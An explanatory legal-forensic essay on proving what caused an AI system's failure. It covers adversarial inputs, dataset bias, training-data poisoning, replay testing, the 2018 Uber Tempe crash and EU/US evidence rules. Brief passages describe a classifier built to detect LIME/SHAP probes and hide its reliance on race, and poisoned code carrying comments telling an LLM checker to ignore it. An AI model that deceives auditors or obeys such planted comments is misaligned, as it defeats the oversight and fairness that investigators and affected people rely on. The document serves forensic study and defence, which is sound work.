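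### Is a possible attack enough to exclude an output?

A court should require some sign of tampering before it excludes an image classifier's output on the ground that someone could have altered the picture to fool the network. No known network withstands all attacks, so if the possibility alone were enough, courts would have to reject nearly every such output, even though most outputs in court probably involve no attack.

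The evidence committee takes the same approach to deepfakes, which are realistic pictures, sound or video fabricated with AI. Under its draft Rule 901(c), a party that calls an item fake must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side must then prove that the item is more likely than not authentic. The committee's note cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which an appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily a text message can be faked, because nothing connected it to the messages in the case.

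The committee has not proposed adopting this rule either. It found few examples of courts facing the problem, and in a court survey only 15 judges reported dealing with deepfakes. *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) reports that the survey covered nearly 1,000 judges.

The draft would not cover every adversarial example, because it applies to fabrication by generative AI, and software can compute a faint perturbation without generating a new picture. It would also miss physical attacks. If a robber wears glasses printed with a pattern that fools the network, the surveillance picture is still authentic. The problem is the reliability of the match, which Rule 702 or a rule like Rule 707 would address better.

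Requiring a sign of tampering that is visible in the picture would be harsh, because the perturbation may be invisible. A gap in the record of who handled the file could be enough instead, as could a match that disappears in the next frame of the same video, particularly if someone had a motive and the opportunity to interfere. The opposing party needs the original file to look for such signs and to have experts test it. If the party offering the output controlled the original and failed to keep it, the court should make that party prove that nobody altered the picture.

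Dataset bias calls for a different rule because it can affect a result even when nothing unusual has happened to the picture. The prosecution should disclose how often the software errs for people comparable to the defendant, without the defendant first having to find a sign of bias in their own photograph. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so the defendant does not have to prove that an attack or bias caused a false match. An alibi may raise reasonable doubt even if nobody discovers why the software matched the wrong person.

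## How to establish what caused a failure

Someone who sues for compensation over a network's error usually has to explain why the error happened, whereas a defendant in a criminal trial does not. Suppose a hospital's chest X-ray classifier reports that a woman's scan is clear, and a year later her doctors find a tumour that was visible on that scan. The network may have made an ordinary error, or dataset bias may have made it worse at reading women's scans. Someone may have altered her image file or planted false examples in the training data. The scanner may have been faulty, or staff may have attached another patient's result to her record.

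The cause of a failure affects who is liable and how to prevent a repeat. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which concerns insurance for AI agents, warns against incident reports that stop at "the chatbot hallucinated". Poisoned training data, an adversarial prompt and badly written developer instructions can all cause the same false answer, but each needs a different remedy.

The table shows the pattern that each cause would typically leave in the hospital's records.

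| Cause | Typical pattern in similar cases | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | Scattered misses, at about the rate found in testing | Test results on comparable scans |
| Dataset bias | More misses for one group or type of scanner | Error rates by group, training data |
| Adversarial input | One miss, or a few that benefit the same person | The original file and a record of who handled it |
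| Poisoned training data | Misses whenever a certain mark is present | Training data and weights |
| Scanner fault | Misses on one machine after a certain date | Maintenance records and test images |
| Operator's mistake | Mix-ups linked to one user or shift | Records of who did what |

### Preserving the model and the input

The investigator first needs the exact version of the network, its settings and the raw image. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks evidence by how quickly it disappears. The contents of a processor's memory may not outlast a single request. The text an agent assembled before acting is usually lost unless the system logged it. Weights and training data last longest, but normally only the developer holds them, so the person harmed often has the least access to the evidence that could best explain the error.

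Investigators use hashes, short codes that software calculates from files, to detect alterations. Any change to a file changes its hash, so matching hashes show that the weights and the image have not changed since the investigator collected them. Different weights may still have produced the output a year earlier, because a provider that runs the network on its own servers may have updated it without telling the hospital. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for a verifiable, time-stamped record that links each output to the version and configuration that produced it.

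The raw image matters because hospitals may compress images for storage, which can erase a faint perturbation. An attack may therefore have occurred even if the compressed copy shows no sign of one.

### Replaying the event

The investigator then runs the preserved network on the preserved image. If the network misses the tumour again, a temporary computer fault or a mix-up of records is an unlikely explanation. Bias, an attack, poisoning and ordinary error all remain possible, because each would produce the same miss again. A scanner fault also remains possible, because the stored image would contain its effects.

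If the network now finds the tumour, the replay may not match the original event, for example because the software that prepares the image has changed. Some systems also use random numbers and can respond differently to the same input, so one replay is not enough. If an agent takes a harmful action in 4% of replays, there is a 96% chance that a single replay will not show it.

### Changing one factor at a time

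Replay is more informative if the investigator changes one thing and keeps everything else the same. Courts commonly use a similar "but for" test to decide whether the harm would have happened without the defect or wrongful act. The investigator might restore an earlier version of the network or erase a mark from the corner of the scan. If the network then finds the tumour, that factor contributed to the error.

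*Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes a related test. Slightly altering an adversarial input usually changes the network's answer, whereas slightly altering an ordinary input usually does not. If the network missed a tumour but finds it after a little noise is added, the investigator should check the file for tampering. But small changes can also alter the answer for an ordinary image close to the decision boundary, and attackers can design patterns that still work after such changes, as the makers of printed patches do.

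Changing one factor at a time can also mislead when a failure has two causes. If either of two faults would have been enough to hide the tumour, correcting only one at a time changes nothing, and the investigator may wrongly rule out both. Testing combinations solves this, but ten factors that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations.

What an investigator can establish depends on their access to the system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine an AI assistant that steers a financial firm's clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs and the assistant's document store, and finds that a suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour on its own. The developer has the weights and training data, and traces the behaviour to poisoned examples. A regulator who can only submit inputs and read outputs can show that the behaviour is systematic, but cannot tell whether it comes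 from the model or from its inputs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have medium confidence in the firm's conclusion, high confidence in the developer's and low confidence in the regulator's, though they warn that even the developer's methods are often approximate in large models.

### Comparing similar cases and inspecting the training data

Comparing the error with results for similar patients, scanners and dates can reveal a pattern. If missed tumours became common on the day the hospital changed scanners, the new scanner may well be the cause, though the pattern does not prove what caused any particular miss. The comparison works only if someone has independently checked which scans contain tumours, because a hospital that checks only the scans its classifier flags will not count the tumours the classifier missed.

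The training data may show that few of the examples came from women, but not that this shortage caused the error. A better test is to train several networks on the original data and several on data balanced by sex. Several of each are needed because training involves chance. If nine of ten networks trained on the original data miss the patient's tumour, and only one of ten trained on the balanced data misses it, the shortage is a very likely cause. This test is expensive, and often only the developer can run it.

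Deliberate tampering is harder to find. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) explain in *FALC* that training datasets are too large to inspect by hand and automatic searches for anomalies are too unreliable. Investigators can rarely tell from a model's behaviour whether someone introduced a property deliberately. Staeves and colleagues recommend starting with ordinary documents, such as test results, audits and version histories, and often examining the model itself last. An email warning that the classifier did badly on women's scans could be better evidence of what the company knew than any analysis of the weights.

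### Tracing an attack after the event

Several research methods try to trace an adversarial input to its source. Nicholson (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, trained a network to identify the attack method and its settings from the perturbation. The network was right 99.4% of the time, but it had to choose among only 17 known possibilities. It also needs the perturbation, which an investigator can calculate exactly only with the unaltered image. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021) reports that software could identify both the attack method and the model used to prepare the attack, but could not recover the settings of a method called DeepFool. Many people may have the same attack tool, so identifying it does not by itself identify the attacker.

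A company can make attacks easier to trace by giving each device a slightly different version of its network. In *Sitatapatra* (2019), researchers could often tell which version an attacker had used to create an adversarial image. This could identify the device the attacker used, although its owner may be another victim.

*NeuroTrace* (2026) describes a way to detect adversarial inputs from records of a network's internal activity. Making these records takes extra time, so the method is better suited to investigations than to live use. The researchers trained the detector on every kind of attack used in their multi-attack test, so its success there is not evidence that it would catch an attacker who knew how it worked.

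To trace a failure to poisoned data, the investigator starts with a misclassified input and looks for the training examples that caused the error. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes two methods for doing this. One repeatedly groups the examples and discards the groups that did not contribute to the error, and the other estimates how much each example influenced it. Both methods did worse when the training data was unbalanced, as medical data often is.

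*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) reports stronger results for models that write program code. Its tool, CodeTracer, searches for the training files that caused a model to produce malicious code. The researchers tried to defeat it by burying the malicious code in harmless code, and by adding comments that told the language model doing the checking to ignore it. CodeTracer still found almost all of the poisoned files. However, it works partly by comparing individual functions, and X-rays don't divide naturally into similar units.

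*TracLLM* (2025) describes how to find the passages in a language model's input that led to a wrong answer. The researchers planted malicious passages themselves, so they could check the results. In a real case, someone must first notice that the answer is wrong.

### Why explanation tools are weak evidence

A heat map of the most influential pixels can look convincing without reflecting anything the network has learned. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained networks' weights with random numbers and found that some popular methods still produced very similar maps.

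People can also manipulate explanations. Amirata Ghorbani, Abubakar Abid and James Zou showed that an imperceptible change to an image can greatly alter the map that explains a network's answer without changing the answer. In 2020, Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built a classifier that decided real cases by race but could deceive LIME and SHAP, two well-known tools that test a classifier on artificially altered copies of a case. The classifier detected these copies and applied a harmless rule to them, so the explanations often hid the role of race. A company could do the same with a model it controls.

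Staeves and colleagues add that nobody has yet evaluated explanation methods for forensic use, and that the methods' results have an unknown margin of error. If a heat map highlights a mark on a scan, the investigator should erase the mark and run the scan through the model again, because the result is better evidence than the heat map.

### From a group's error rate to one person's case

A patient who cannot get the network retrained may have to rely on statistics. Suppose the classifier missed tumours in 20 of 1,000 men and 60 of 1,000 women who had them, an overall rate of 0.04. If the true rates were equal, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be

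√(0.04 × 0.96 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) = 0.0088.

The actual difference is 0.04, which is about 4.6 standard errors (z). Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 200,000 tests.

Lawyers distinguish general causation (whether something can cause this kind of harm) from individual causation (whether it did so in the claimant's case). The pedestrian-detector example used a short form of the argument from the first to the second. For the patient, it runs as follows:

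1. At the men's rate, the classifier would have missed 20 of the women's tumours.
2. Bias caused the other 40 misses, which are two thirds of the 60.
3. Nothing distinguishes the claimant from the other 59 women.
4. The probability that bias caused the miss in her case is therefore about 67%, which is more likely than not.

The result exceeds 50% whenever one rate is more than double the other. In 1995, when the *Daubert* case returned to a federal appeals court, the judges required statistical proof that the drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

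We can infer from the value of z that the rates differ, but not why. If women's tumours were smaller and even an unbiased network would have missed 35 of them, bias would account for only 25 of the 60 misses, or 42%. The ratio between the rates is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.8 to 4.9, so the excess could account for anywhere from 45% to 80% of the 60 misses. The women's rate is almost certainly higher, and probably more than double.

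The claimant may also differ from the other women. If all the extra misses came from a new scanner and the hospital had used the old one for her, the average would greatly overstate the chance that bias caused her miss. But two thirds may also be too low, because an unbiased network might have missed 20 different women, in which case bias caused all 60 of the original misses.

The patient must also show that the miss harmed her. If earlier treatment would have helped only half of such patients, whatever the cause of the miss, the probability that bias caused her harm falls to 2/3 × 1/2, or one third. Some judges are reluctant to decide an individual's case on statistics alone, and several members of the UK Supreme Court expressed such doubts in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011).

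### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

Detailed logs can make statistics less important. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The table shows part of the car's log.

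| Seconds before impact | What the system classified her as | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; system holds back braking for one second |
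| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; system plans to slow gradually |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, and the system reported no fault. The problem was how the system predicted her path. It was not designed to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. It also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was walking across the road. The log does not show why the classification kept changing. The training data may have included too few pictures of people pushing bicycles, but testing this would require access to that data.

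Volvo, which built the car, also simulated the crash with its own automatic braking turned on. That braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with newer software, and the car avoided it. Both companies had an interest in the result. Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors. Uber had changed several parts of its software, so its simulation did not isolate the effect of the assumption about pedestrians.

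The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. A television show was streaming on her account, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision were among the contributing factors. The agency does not assign legal blame, and a federal statute bars the use of its report in lawsuits for damages. A claimant would therefore have to get the logs and prove the facts separately.

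### Logs and incident reports under the AI Act

In 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues warned that developers were not designing machine-learning systems with later investigations in mind. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, addresses this by requiring that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. For remote face identification, the log must cover at least the time of each use, the database searched, any input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. Inputs that produced no match need not be logged, so if a wanted man's patterned glasses prevented a match, there may be no record of him.

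Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months. Logs kept only for that minimum could be gone by the time a missed tumour is discovered a year later. Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years, but this documentation describes the system and doesn't record what happened to an individual patient's scan.

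Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, such as serious harm to someone's health. They must report as soon as they establish that a link with the system is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. For medical devices such as the X-ray classifier, the article covers only breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. Injuries fall under the separate reporting rules for devices.

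The provider must also investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The article does not require their permission, so authorities that want an unaltered copy need to act quickly. They can demand the logs but must keep them confidential, so the person harmed does not automatically receive them.

### Disclosure and presumptions in lawsuits

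For products covered by the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Article 9 lets a claimant ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The claimant must first present enough to make the claim plausible, and disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can order the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence consists of a model's millions of weights.

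Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but eases it with presumptions. The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use. According to the preamble, a product that lacks a legally required logging function also counts as not meeting a safety requirement.

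If the patient establishes a defect and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. A missed tumour in a woman is typical of a classifier that reads women's scans badly, so the patient might not need the two-thirds calculation. If proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, for example because the network is so complex, she need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The provider can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that networks trained on balanced data miss the same tumour.

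US law relies more on discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand evidence from the other. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a claimant can seek any relevant, unprivileged evidence that is proportionate to the case. The claimant's lawyers can question the company's engineers under oath and subpoena other companies' records, which Article 9 does not provide for. Discovery can be very expensive, and privilege can keep important tests secret, as it did in the Workday case. US courts have no general equivalent of Article 10, although many let jurors infer a defect from an accident of a kind that normally results from one.

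The two systems also treat missing evidence differently. If a US company loses electronic records it should have kept for a foreseeable lawsuit, Rule 37(e) allows the judge to tell jurors to presume the records were unfavourable, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. Article 10's presumption requires no such intention when a defendant fails to disclose evidence. But Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a provider that lawfully deleted its logs after six months may avoid the presumption.
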